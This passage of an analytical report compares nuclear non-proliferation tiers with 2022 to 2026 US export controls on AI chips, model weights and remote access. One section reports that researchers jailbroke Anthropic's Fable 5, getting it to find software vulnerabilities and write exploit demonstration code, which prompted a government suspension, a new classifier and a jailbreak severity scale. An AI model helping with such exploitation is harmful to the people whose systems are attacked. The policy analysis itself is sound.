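The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, ended without a vote because its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided he had no consensus and did not submit his final draft. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its facilities.

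The disarmament promises had already shrunk by then. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared from the first draft or lost force:

- criticism of states that were modernising and enlarging their arsenals;
- support for a successor to New START;
- stronger wording on binding promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them;
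- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

The last item sums up the lower tier's main complaint about the 1995 extension. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear powers, although divided on much else, worked together to remove specific commitments. However, other members defeated an American attempt to delete support for the test ban treaty.

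Analysts disagree about what the failure means. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a third deadlock over a single regional issue and concludes that these conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also names the Iran conflict as the primary cause. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, argues that the Iranian dispute distracts from the weakness of the draft.

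Goodman is probably right about the immediate cause. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy 2026) reports that agreement seemed within reach until the end, which means that most non-nuclear states were prepared to accept the weakened text. Afterwards Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and three other states said that many non-nuclear governments had shown considerable flexibility and the nuclear powers too little. They had an interest in saying so, but the successive drafts support their claim. Wan's criticism helps explain why adopting the draft would have done little to settle the older grievance.

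The conference also did not adopt a modest reform in the draft, which would have set aside time at the next review for members to question the nuclear powers on their national reports. The United States, supported by Japan, proposed adopting the passage on the review process separately. Russia and China opposed splitting the package, so the passage failed with the rest of the draft. The American delegate made the strongest attack on the conference itself, saying it might mark the end of the review process's relevance.

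Earlier failures did not stop states from joining the treaty. The 1990 conference also ended without a final document, and France, China, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all joined within eight years. But three failures in a row are new. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, published by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA before the conference, said that the treaty kept its "formal universality" while its authority was increasingly in question. India rejected the treaty, which gives the institute some reason to take this view. *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), from the research group BASIC in Britain, which belongs to the treaty, makes a similar point: governments increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate promises and no longer as parts of one bargain. The next review conference is due in 2031.

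### Building rival forums

The most direct attempt to remove the two tiers is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. States adopted it at the UN on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. The nuclear-armed states and most of their allies did not take part. The treaty came into force in January 2021, and 74 states had joined by late 2025, well under half the NPT's membership.

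The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids every member to develop, possess or use nuclear weapons, with no cut-off date that lets some keep them. A nuclear-armed state may join if it agrees to destroy its arsenal on a timetable. Supporters negotiated the treaty in a body where a majority could adopt the text, so the nuclear powers could not veto it as they can veto amendments to the NPT. The treaty addresses the charges of unequal status and exclusion from rule-making, but it binds none of the states whose weapons caused the complaint.

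The ban treaty challenges the NPT's inequality more than the NPT itself. Its preamble calls the NPT the cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation, and its members have stayed in both treaties. Critics object that it does not require states to accept the Additional Protocol if they have not already done so. Leaving out that requirement spared the drafters a dispute with countries like Brazil, but it also means the treaty does little to improve inspections.

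Governments' choices about the ban treaty, which sets the same rules for all its members, also differ from what their speeches would suggest. South Africa, which had already given up its bombs and accepted the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol, ratified the ban in 2019. It is the only one of the six states in the table to have done so. Brazil signed in 2017 but has not ratified. Argentina and Egypt voted for the text but never signed. India and Pakistan boycotted the negotiations, although India had called for universal disarmament for decades.

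China's UN resolutions on peaceful uses are a looser kind of rival forum, since they move the argument about export controls from closed groups to an assembly where every state has a vote. Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa supported all three resolutions while belonging to at least one of the criticised groups. Brazil and Argentina both abstained in 2022, but in 2024 Brazil voted yes and Argentina voted no. Their long history of complaint is shared, so it cannot explain the difference. A better explanation is Argentina's change of government in December 2023, which brought the country closer to Washington.

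The grievance has had its clearest influence on support for the ban treaty and the resolutions, both of which would have had fewer supporters without it. There is good evidence for this, and equally good evidence that the results have been limited. SIPRI found few if any signs that the resolutions had harmed the supplier groups' work. It thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine had done far more damage, since three of the groups need Russia's consent for important decisions.

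The resolutions could matter more later. The 2024 text encourages states to formulate "guiding principles" for technology transfers, which would give governments outside the supplier groups a chance to write their own rules. Many states that voted for the resolutions or abstained have copied the groups' control lists into their national laws, often with Western help. SIPRI is concerned that they might become less willing to do so. A country could stop updating its list without leaving a treaty or announcing a refusal.

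## Country tiers for AI chips and model weights, 2022–2025

The United States began restricting other countries' access to frontier AI in October 2022 under its own export law. It wanted controls aimed at China and could not use the Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group that covers electronics, because members had agreed not to direct it against any state.

American officials started with chips because chips are physical and few firms make them. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors running for months. Nvidia and a few other American companies design most of them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. By regulating a handful of companies, officials can reach most of the world's supply and count the chips that cross a border. They cannot do that with model weights, which are files that a thief can copy and send abroad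 at once. Stopping deliveries of chips has less effect than stopping deliveries of reactor fuel, because the chips a country already has keep working.

The first rules appeared in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports. The bureau required licences to send China advanced chips and goods for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories, and it claimed authority over some chips made abroad with American technology. It said that China could use advanced chips for weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*, officials had already told Nvidia and AMD in late August that some sales to China would need a licence.

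In October 2023 the bureau extended the licence requirement to other "destinations of concern", reusing country groups from older controls. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates came under the chip rules partly because they were in a group drawn up for missile technology.

### Three groups of countries

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much wider rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This AI Diffusion Rule would require a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions and caps that sorted buyers into three groups.

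The top group was the United States and 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips for use anywhere in the group without a licence. The bottom group was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, where the existing near-ban continued. All other countries were in the middle group and faced caps. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the middle group at about 120 countries.

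The location of a company's headquarters also mattered. A Brazilian bank buying chips for a data centre in Frankfurt would have needed a licence that a German bank would not have.

The bureau gave two tests for the top group. A country needed measures to prevent diversion of advanced technology, and an "ecosystem" in which firms would use AI to advance the shared interests of the United States and its allies. Officials could check the first against a country's laws and enforcement record, but the second was a political judgment. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members made the list. Poland, Portugal and Austria were left out, as were Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, India and Brazil. Poland, Switzerland and Brazil belong to both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime, and India belongs to three of the four supplier groups, so Washington had already accepted their export controls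 for missile parts. The bureau published no assessment of individual countries and no procedure for applying to join the top group.

### What the caps allowed

The bureau measured computing power in "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI at the time, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The table converts the bureau's limits into H100s at that rate.

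| Buyer or route | Limit | In H100s | Control design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company based and buying in the top group | None | No limit | Country list |
| Small orders by any buyer outside the bottom group | 26.9 million a year per buyer | 1,700 | Quantity criterion, with a list of barred countries |
| Ordinary licences for a middle-group country | 790 million in total, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Country list |
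| The same, after assurances from its government | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 | Criteria, judged by Washington |
| Company with "national" approved status, per country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000 to 320,000 | Criteria |
| Top-group company with "universal" approved status | 25% of its computing power outside the top group, 7% in any one such country | Depends on the company | Country list, then criteria |

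For most universities and businesses, 1,700 H100s a year would have been more than enough. The national cap mattered to anyone planning large data centres, and it was the same for India as for Luxembourg. By mid-2026 India's government had built a shared pool of more than 34,000 AI chips. If every chip were equivalent to an H100 and had been imported under ordinary licences after 2024, that pool alone would have used about two-thirds of India's allocation.

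The bureau said that the cap would let middle-group countries develop any model short of the frontier. In principle it allowed slightly more, since 50,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed could perform 10²⁶ operations, the bureau's threshold for a frontier model, in about two months. But a government would have had to gather nearly every chip in the country into one cluster, and the bureau expected frontier developers to move on to larger clusters. It set the higher limits for approved companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

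### How to earn a higher limit

A data-centre company in the middle group could apply for national status, country by country. It had to list its customers and show that it could guard its chips and screen its staff. It would report its chip inventory twice a year, and American officials could inspect its records on site. It also had to be able to prove that the chips had not left the country. The bureau suggested doing this by timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers. Light in a fibre cable travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within one millisecond must be within about 100 km of the server.

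The bureau asked companies to side with the United States over China as well as to protect the chips. Applicants had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, report Chinese investors, and follow American rules on investing in China as if they were American companies.

The charge of unequal burden is partly true of this system. A German company buying for its own use at home signed a one-time certificate, while a Brazilian competitor that wanted a similar quantity had to undergo vetting and reporting. But American companies that wanted universal status to build data centres abroad faced nearly the same security conditions as applicants for national status, whereas the five nuclear powers largely exempted themselves from inspection under the NPT. Still, the bureau aimed to decide universal applications within 30 days and promised to add no further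 conditions, while it set no such deadline for national applications and kept the right to add conditions.

National status also required an arrangement between the applicant's government and the US government, so a well-run company could be refused because its government had not reached one. A government could give similar assurances to raise its national cap, but could at most double the cap. A middle-group country could therefore improve its position through its own efforts without reaching the top group.

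### The first control on model weights

The rule also put unpublished model weights under export control for the first time, covering models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The bureau treated training computation as a rough measure of capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

The control exempted published weights, which anyone can download, and closed models less capable than the best published one. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever anyone, including a Chinese company, released a stronger open model. The bureau knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at the time. It judged that the benefits of open release, including those to small firms and safety researchers, outweighed the risks for now.

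The control applied to closed models above a set threshold, but who could receive the weights depended on a country list. Companies based in the top group could store the weights in any country outside the bottom group if the site was secure. Officials would presume denial for everyone else, with no quota like the one for chips. The control also applied to some models made outside the United States. A French developer that trained a closed model above the threshold on controlled chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to an Indian partner, and officials would have presumed denial. The same developer could have published the weights without permission.

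The storage conditions were detailed. They included:

- the security standard the US government requires for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, with a yearly outside audit;
- server rooms without windows, and guards or alarms with a 15-minute response time;
- dedicated storage devices that no other organisation used;
- limits on how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights.

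The last condition was stricter for any connection fast enough for a thief to extract the weights within six months, which had to be a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For one terabyte of weights, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home broadband line.

The bureau put no new limits on using models over the internet. A hospital in Kenya could still send questions to an American model that no Kenyan company was allowed to hold. This weakens the charge that the controls deny peaceful use, but only while the provider and its government keep the service open.

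### The case for the rule and the case against it

The bureau's first argument for the rule was the risk that model weights would be stolen. Anyone who holds a model's weights can more easily remove the safeguards its developer built in, and a terrorist group that stole one copy could keep the model's full abilities permanently. Chinese companies had already bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the sales needed no licence, so the bureau wanted to monitor sales everywhere. It also argued that slowing the spread of the largest clusters would give developers time to understand each generation of models and build protections before the next one spread.

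This is a good argument for licensing large sales and securing weights. It does less to justify the country groups, since the bureau did not explain why a cluster in Lisbon was riskier than one in Madrid. Besides theft, the bureau was concerned with American technological leadership, which it counted as a national security interest in itself. It required American companies with universal status to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Chips in Japan or Britain did not count toward that half, which is hard to explain by the risk of diversion.

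Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the European commissioners responsible for technology and trade, objected on the day of publication that the rule restricted some EU members but not others. They called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. This was mainly a charge of selective exception, and a strong one, since the rule treated Spain and Portugal differently although they share a single market and the same EU export control regulation. Switzerland and Israel had similar grounds for complaint. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls in the name of national security, which is closer to a charge of denial of peaceful use. The rule barely changed China's position, but China stood to gain if middle-group countries resented theirs.

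The charge of exclusion from rule-making also had a factual basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule without inviting public comment on a draft. Foreign governments could comment only afterwards, on the same terms as any member of the public. The bureau had received 67 comments from all sources by mid-May.

American companies made a commercial version of the complaint about status. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in February 2025 that customers in the middle group could not be confident of future supply and would turn to China. Microsoft had a commercial interest in filling its data centres, but the argument does not depend on his motives, since India made the same calculation about reactor fuel after Tarapur. Ned Finkle of Nvidia objected that the rule covered technology already found in gaming computers. His objection was weaker because the bureau had exempted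 chips not designed or marketed for data centres, except in the bottom group.

### From published tiers to private bargains

Exporters were due to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that the bureau promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The repeal came only in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). One reason the Commerce Department gave was that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The United States had never made a similar concession about the NPT. The concession was easier to make about a previous administration's rule, and the near-ban on China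 stayed in place.

During a visit to the Gulf that same week, President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. News reports described a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, whereas ordinary licences under the abandoned rule would have allowed about 50,000 H100s over three years. The Emirates could offer capital and cheap energy. A country with neither had lost a published cap it could plan around and now had to negotiate with officials bound by no stated conditions.

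*Don't bet on an AI trickle-down*, written in mid-2026 for The Indian Express by an Indian analyst at the Observer Research Foundation, argued that the tiers had given way to a "more discretionary, country-by-country regime", but that the principle of rationed access had survived and hardened. It objected that Washington could extend or revoke access at will, while cheap open models drew India towards China. The article drew comparisons with vaccine hoarding, the Strait of Hormuz and rare-earth controls, but did not mention the nuclear suppliers or the cryogenic engine. Its main legal recommendation was still binding guarantees of supply in place of "goodwill that expires with an election", which is close to what India had sought for its reactors in 2006.

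## Limits on foreign access to frontier AI in 2026

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited the chips and model weights that foreign companies could hold, but not their use of American models over the internet. In June 2026 the US government restricted that use too, and for nineteen days nobody abroad could access one American developer's newest models.

### The directive of 12 June

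Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model. The company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic says it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

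According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government directed the company on 12 June to suspend access to two models for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States. This covered Indian engineers in Bengaluru as well as any on Anthropic's own staff in California. American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not check nationality as requests came in, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

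A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

The directive separated Americans from everyone else, so it treated Britons and Iranians alike, although the Diffusion Rule had put their countries in opposite groups. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but British users still lost access to the model. The complaint of "passport apartheid" fits the directive better than the chip rules, which sort buyers by location and headquarters.

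### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Most of what the public knows about the government's reason therefore comes from Anthropic, the company subject to the order.

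Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and the results ordinary. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all those it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could write the same demonstration code. If the tests are right, the directive kept Germans from using an American model for a task that a Chinese model could do. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

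The company had a commercial interest in this argument, and the tests were its own. Officials also had reason to act quickly, because the model was three days old, its less restricted version was exceptionally good at hacking, and they could not yet know how much further the jailbreak would go. But these were reasons to suspend the model for everyone, since an American criminal could have used the same prompts. Officials probably singled out foreigners because they were using export law, which governs what reaches foreigners.

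### Who got access back, and on what terms

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. These organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Until then the shutdown had affected Americans and foreigners equally, whatever the directive intended. For the next few days, access to Mythos 5 depended on nationality. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with officials on access for other partners, including some abroad. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

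Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. It says the classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time, at the price of refusing more harmless programming requests. The company also made four commitments:

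- to give government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release;
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a common, voluntary security standard for frontier developers.

Anthropic does not describe these commitments as conditions for lifting the controls, and some of them continue older work. But it announced them together with the model's return to the market, and other developers will have noticed this. The first three commitments are to the American government. Users in Brazil or France also lost access to the model, but their governments got no right to early warning or a say in the next decision.

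Anthropic argued that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale that rates a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily someone can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models gave the same help.

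A published scale would make another sudden order easier to challenge. It would also set criteria based on danger, regardless of the user's nationality. But American companies are writing it, and Anthropic hopes it can become the start of a template for global coordination. Other governments could then receive finished guidelines, as buyers of rocket technology did in 1987.

### When the company chooses

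Companies were already limiting access before the government stepped in. Anthropic lets selected partners use Mythos for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. OpenAI likewise announced in September that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

There is a good case for limits of this kind. A model that finds security holes is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so defenders gain if they can use it first and repair what it finds. People in other countries benefit too, because when Microsoft repairs a hole in Windows, its customers in Kenya also get the repair.

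The benefit extends only to the partners' own software. Microsoft and Google will not check a Kenyan bank's own payment system or the control software of a Brazilian dam. If attackers later obtain a comparable model, these systems will still be unrepaired. Foreign operators of critical systems therefore have the strongest claim to join such programmes, stronger than that of a foreign company that just wants the best programming assistant.

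A company choosing its customers has no duty to treat countries equally, and a rejected applicant has no treaty to cite, so it is hard to accuse Anthropic or OpenAI of excluding other countries from rule-making. The charge became easier to make in June, when Anthropic needed the US government's approval to restore its chosen partners' access to Mythos 5. A bank in São Paulo now has to satisfy an American company and may also have to satisfy American officials, who put domestic organisations first.

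Fable 5 relies on classifiers instead of selecting customers. The classifiers apply the same tests to a request from Nairobi as to one from New York, so no user has a privileged status. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so all users face more refusals. The method is also imperfect. Anthropic thinks that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which helps to explain why companies reserve the most dangerous abilities for people they trust.

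### Delhi, the G7 and Beijing

India had reason to expect better treatment than most countries because it belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. The June directive still covered Indians. Indian editorials discussed the country's dependence on American models, and Washington gave Delhi an assurance about access. The assurance is a useful sign of intent, but the June order took effect on the day it arrived, and a diplomatic promise would not have kept the service running that evening. An Indian Express article recognized this problem and asked for binding guarantees of supply.

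Within the Group of Seven, the idea of "trusted partners" would answer the complaint of allies such as Britain, whose citizens had been treated the same as Iranians. Other countries would judge its fairness by how partners were chosen. If the members named the partners, a country such as Brazil would have nothing to work towards. A government could at least argue that it qualified if the members published conditions, such as secure data centres and laws against theft.

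Two other forums are open to more countries. The United Nations held a dialogue on AI governance in July, open to all 193 of its members. China has set up its own AI cooperation organisation, which has only 29 signatories but gives governments outside the American partnerships somewhere to raise their complaint. Xi Jinping, China's president, has used the phrase "new historical injustice", linking unequal access to AI with older grievances of poorer countries against richer ones.

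Reports that Beijing may limit foreign access to Chinese models make this position harder to sustain. Many of the best Chinese models have published weights, so copies that companies in India or Kenya have already downloaded would keep working, but a limit would cut those companies off from later versions. It would also suggest that China, like the United States, objects to restrictions mainly when others impose them. Governments that had turned to Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington would then depend on decisions made in both Washington and Beijing.

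### The November rule on rented computing power

Earlier US controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but a Chinese developer could rent time on the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) was meant to prevent this. The bureau released the rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November.

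The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that allegedly passed Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, briefly lost his job over the affair. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives certain companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that the Diffusion Rule used. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's conversion of the limit to about 750 Nvidia H100s.

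Suppose a data centre in Portugal wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese start-up. That is about 15.8 million units, so a company that knows of the plan needs a licence to sell it the chips. The seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers, and if the centre will not say, the bureau presumes that the seller knew of the plan. If the centre already owns the chips and takes on the start-up later, the centre itself needs the licence, even though no chip has moved. A licence is still needed if the centre divides the chips between two linked sites, because the bureau adds them together, or if it rents them to a Dutch firm that trains models for the start-up.

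The limit is far below what a frontier model needs. At 40% of top speed, 750 H100s would take almost 11 years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that the Diffusion Rule treated as the frontier threshold. A low limit makes it harder for a Chinese developer to gather computing power in small amounts from many operators, but it also covers much ordinary business. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover anything that generates text, images or software. A Chinese retailer could therefore use unlimited foreign computing power to rank its products, but might need a licence for a large customer-service chatbot. The charge that the controls deny peaceful use has some substance here, although officials will decide applications case by case.

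The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over such sales, which suggests it thought it needed one. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that American agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

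The rule gives existing contracts little protection. Data centres already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The rule does not define the "significant volume" that triggers this requirement. The 90-day grace period is much shorter than the roughly two years Congress allowed before its new conditions applied to India's reactor fuel.

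The bureau also claimed that its older controls had always covered chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company was the main remote user, and it told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's assertions about past deployments "contestable". Foreign operators could comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, but it became binding on them before they could do so.

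### Five countries on a list

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The bureau says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others. The bureau also repealed the Diffusion Rule's three country groups and its control on model weights. Exports to most countries in the former middle group no longer require a licence based on destination alone.

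| Destination | Licence for advanced chips | How officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargo | Required | Presume denial, except for some less powerful chips for China and Macau |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Required, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States | Case by case |
| Countries in two older control groups, including Saudi Arabia | Required | Presume approval |
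| United Arab Emirates | Required, except for approved companies | Presume approval |
| Most other countries | Only for data centres that exceed the limit for Chinese and similar customers | Case by case |

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the factors officials weigh when reviewing each licence for the five countries: American security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how far it cooperates with the bureau on enforcement. A government that improves its controls or cooperates more should help its companies' applications. But these criteria apply to individual sales, and meeting them does not take the country off the list.

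The evidence against the Southeast Asian countries is fairly strong. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese firms over the previous two years had passed through the region. The White House has said that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand.

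Brazil's treatment is harder to explain. Ryan Fedasiuk, an American analyst who supports the rule, called the country "the outlier" in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. He suggested that it was a growing centre of computing with weak rules on disclosing who runs a company, but said he did not follow it closely. Brazil, which recently chaired both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, now faces a less favourable review than Saudi Arabia, which belongs to neither. Washington can answer that controlling missile parts well does not prevent a front company from renting out chips, but Brazilians cannot test that answer without a published assessment.

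Political partnership did not protect Singapore either. Singapore and India both belong to Pax Silica, but only Singapore is among the five countries. This supports the bureau's claim that it chose countries by the risk of diversion. The case of the Emirates supports the claim less, because a separate American rule of July 2026 gave them favourable treatment.

The exemption for companies with American headquarters is the most unequal part of the design. A Brazilian firm building a data centre in São Paulo needs a licence for its chips, while an American firm building one next door does not, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. The reason is that American officials can more easily investigate and punish a company based in the United States, and the American firm must still obey the limit on serving Chinese customers. But if monthly reports are enough to track chips in an American-owned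 building, the bureau could have offered the same terms to local companies that accepted inspections, through a procedure like the one in the Diffusion Rule.

The rule will probably move ownership of chips towards American companies. Hendrichs expects it to affect Chinese-linked operators most, but also anyone who wants to own chips, such as telephone companies, research institutes and governments building national AI systems. Those who rent from an American cloud provider will be less affected. A university in Jakarta could still use advanced chips, but more often as an American company's customer, and an American service can stop quickly, as had just happened in June.

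Another provision affects allies by barring chip designers headquartered outside a set of favoured countries from qualifying as "authorized". Factories may then need a licence to ship the most advanced chips those companies design. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists Israel among the affected countries and predicts immediate disruption for Israeli designers, unless the bureau has already approved them individually.

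### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has the most at stake of the Southeast Asian countries. Data centres and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027 in the worst case, a six-month disruption. Even that would be a modest loss for an economy that grew by 5.5% in the third quarter.

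Malaysia's government did not call the US restrictions on AI chips discriminatory. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for clarification and said he would notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements once he officially received them (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The next day his deputy told parliament that customs and enforcement agencies would help review chip shipments for illegal re-export (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

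A week later Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in an interview, "We will comply" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). The United States had also blacklisted three companies that it said were Malaysian. Malaysia replied that only two were, and promised to tell data centres not to serve any of the three.

Malaysia had good reasons to comply whether or not it thought the rule fair. Amir said that the country's largest cloud operators are mostly Western, and the American ones are exempt from the new licence if their shipments are reported. The bureau had also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in its export rules. Malaysia had little to gain from complaining publicly, so its silence is weak evidence of how it regards the list.

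On 1 December, Johari told parliament that his officials lacked the basic information to enforce the curbs. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The admission supports Washington's view that chips could leave Malaysia unnoticed. American exporters must report their sales to the bureau, but Malaysia, which the bureau may punish for tolerating evasion, has to ask the United States for a list of its own importers.

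## What the nuclear and missile record predicts for frontier AI

Malaysia accepted the American chip rule without calling it unfair, whereas India, Brazil and Egypt spent decades arguing against nuclear controls. The older cases therefore don't automatically apply to frontier AI, but they support six testable predictions about how governments will respond to limits on it.

| Prediction | Historical basis | What would refute it |
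|---|---|---|
| Capable outsiders object first | India, Brazil and Argentina, which had nuclear programmes, led the resistance to the NPT | States with almost no computing power lead the campaign against a control that India, Brazil and the Gulf states accept |
| Denial delays a capable state, then feeds domestic substitutes | India's reactors and cryogenic engine | A well-funded state stays cut off for ten years and still has nothing comparable of its own |
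| An exception moves the complaint to others | Pakistan after India's 2008 waiver | Similar states watch a neighbour gain an exemption and neither complain nor ask for the same |
| States refuse added duties more often than they leave | Brazil and Egypt refuse the Additional Protocol; only North Korea has left the NPT | Several states quit an AI agreement over unequal terms while the rest accept each new duty |
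| Excluded states join rival forums | The nuclear ban treaty and China's UN resolutions | Excluded states work only through American-led bodies and let the alternatives lapse |
| Rivals accept mutual inspection where they resist outsiders | Argentina and Brazil | Rivals with similar abilities admit a neutral agency's inspectors but not each other's |

The prediction about refusing new duties has the most evidence, drawn from more than fifty years of choices by about 190 NPT members. The prediction about mutual inspection is based on a single success, and North and South Korea tried the same thing and failed.

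### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

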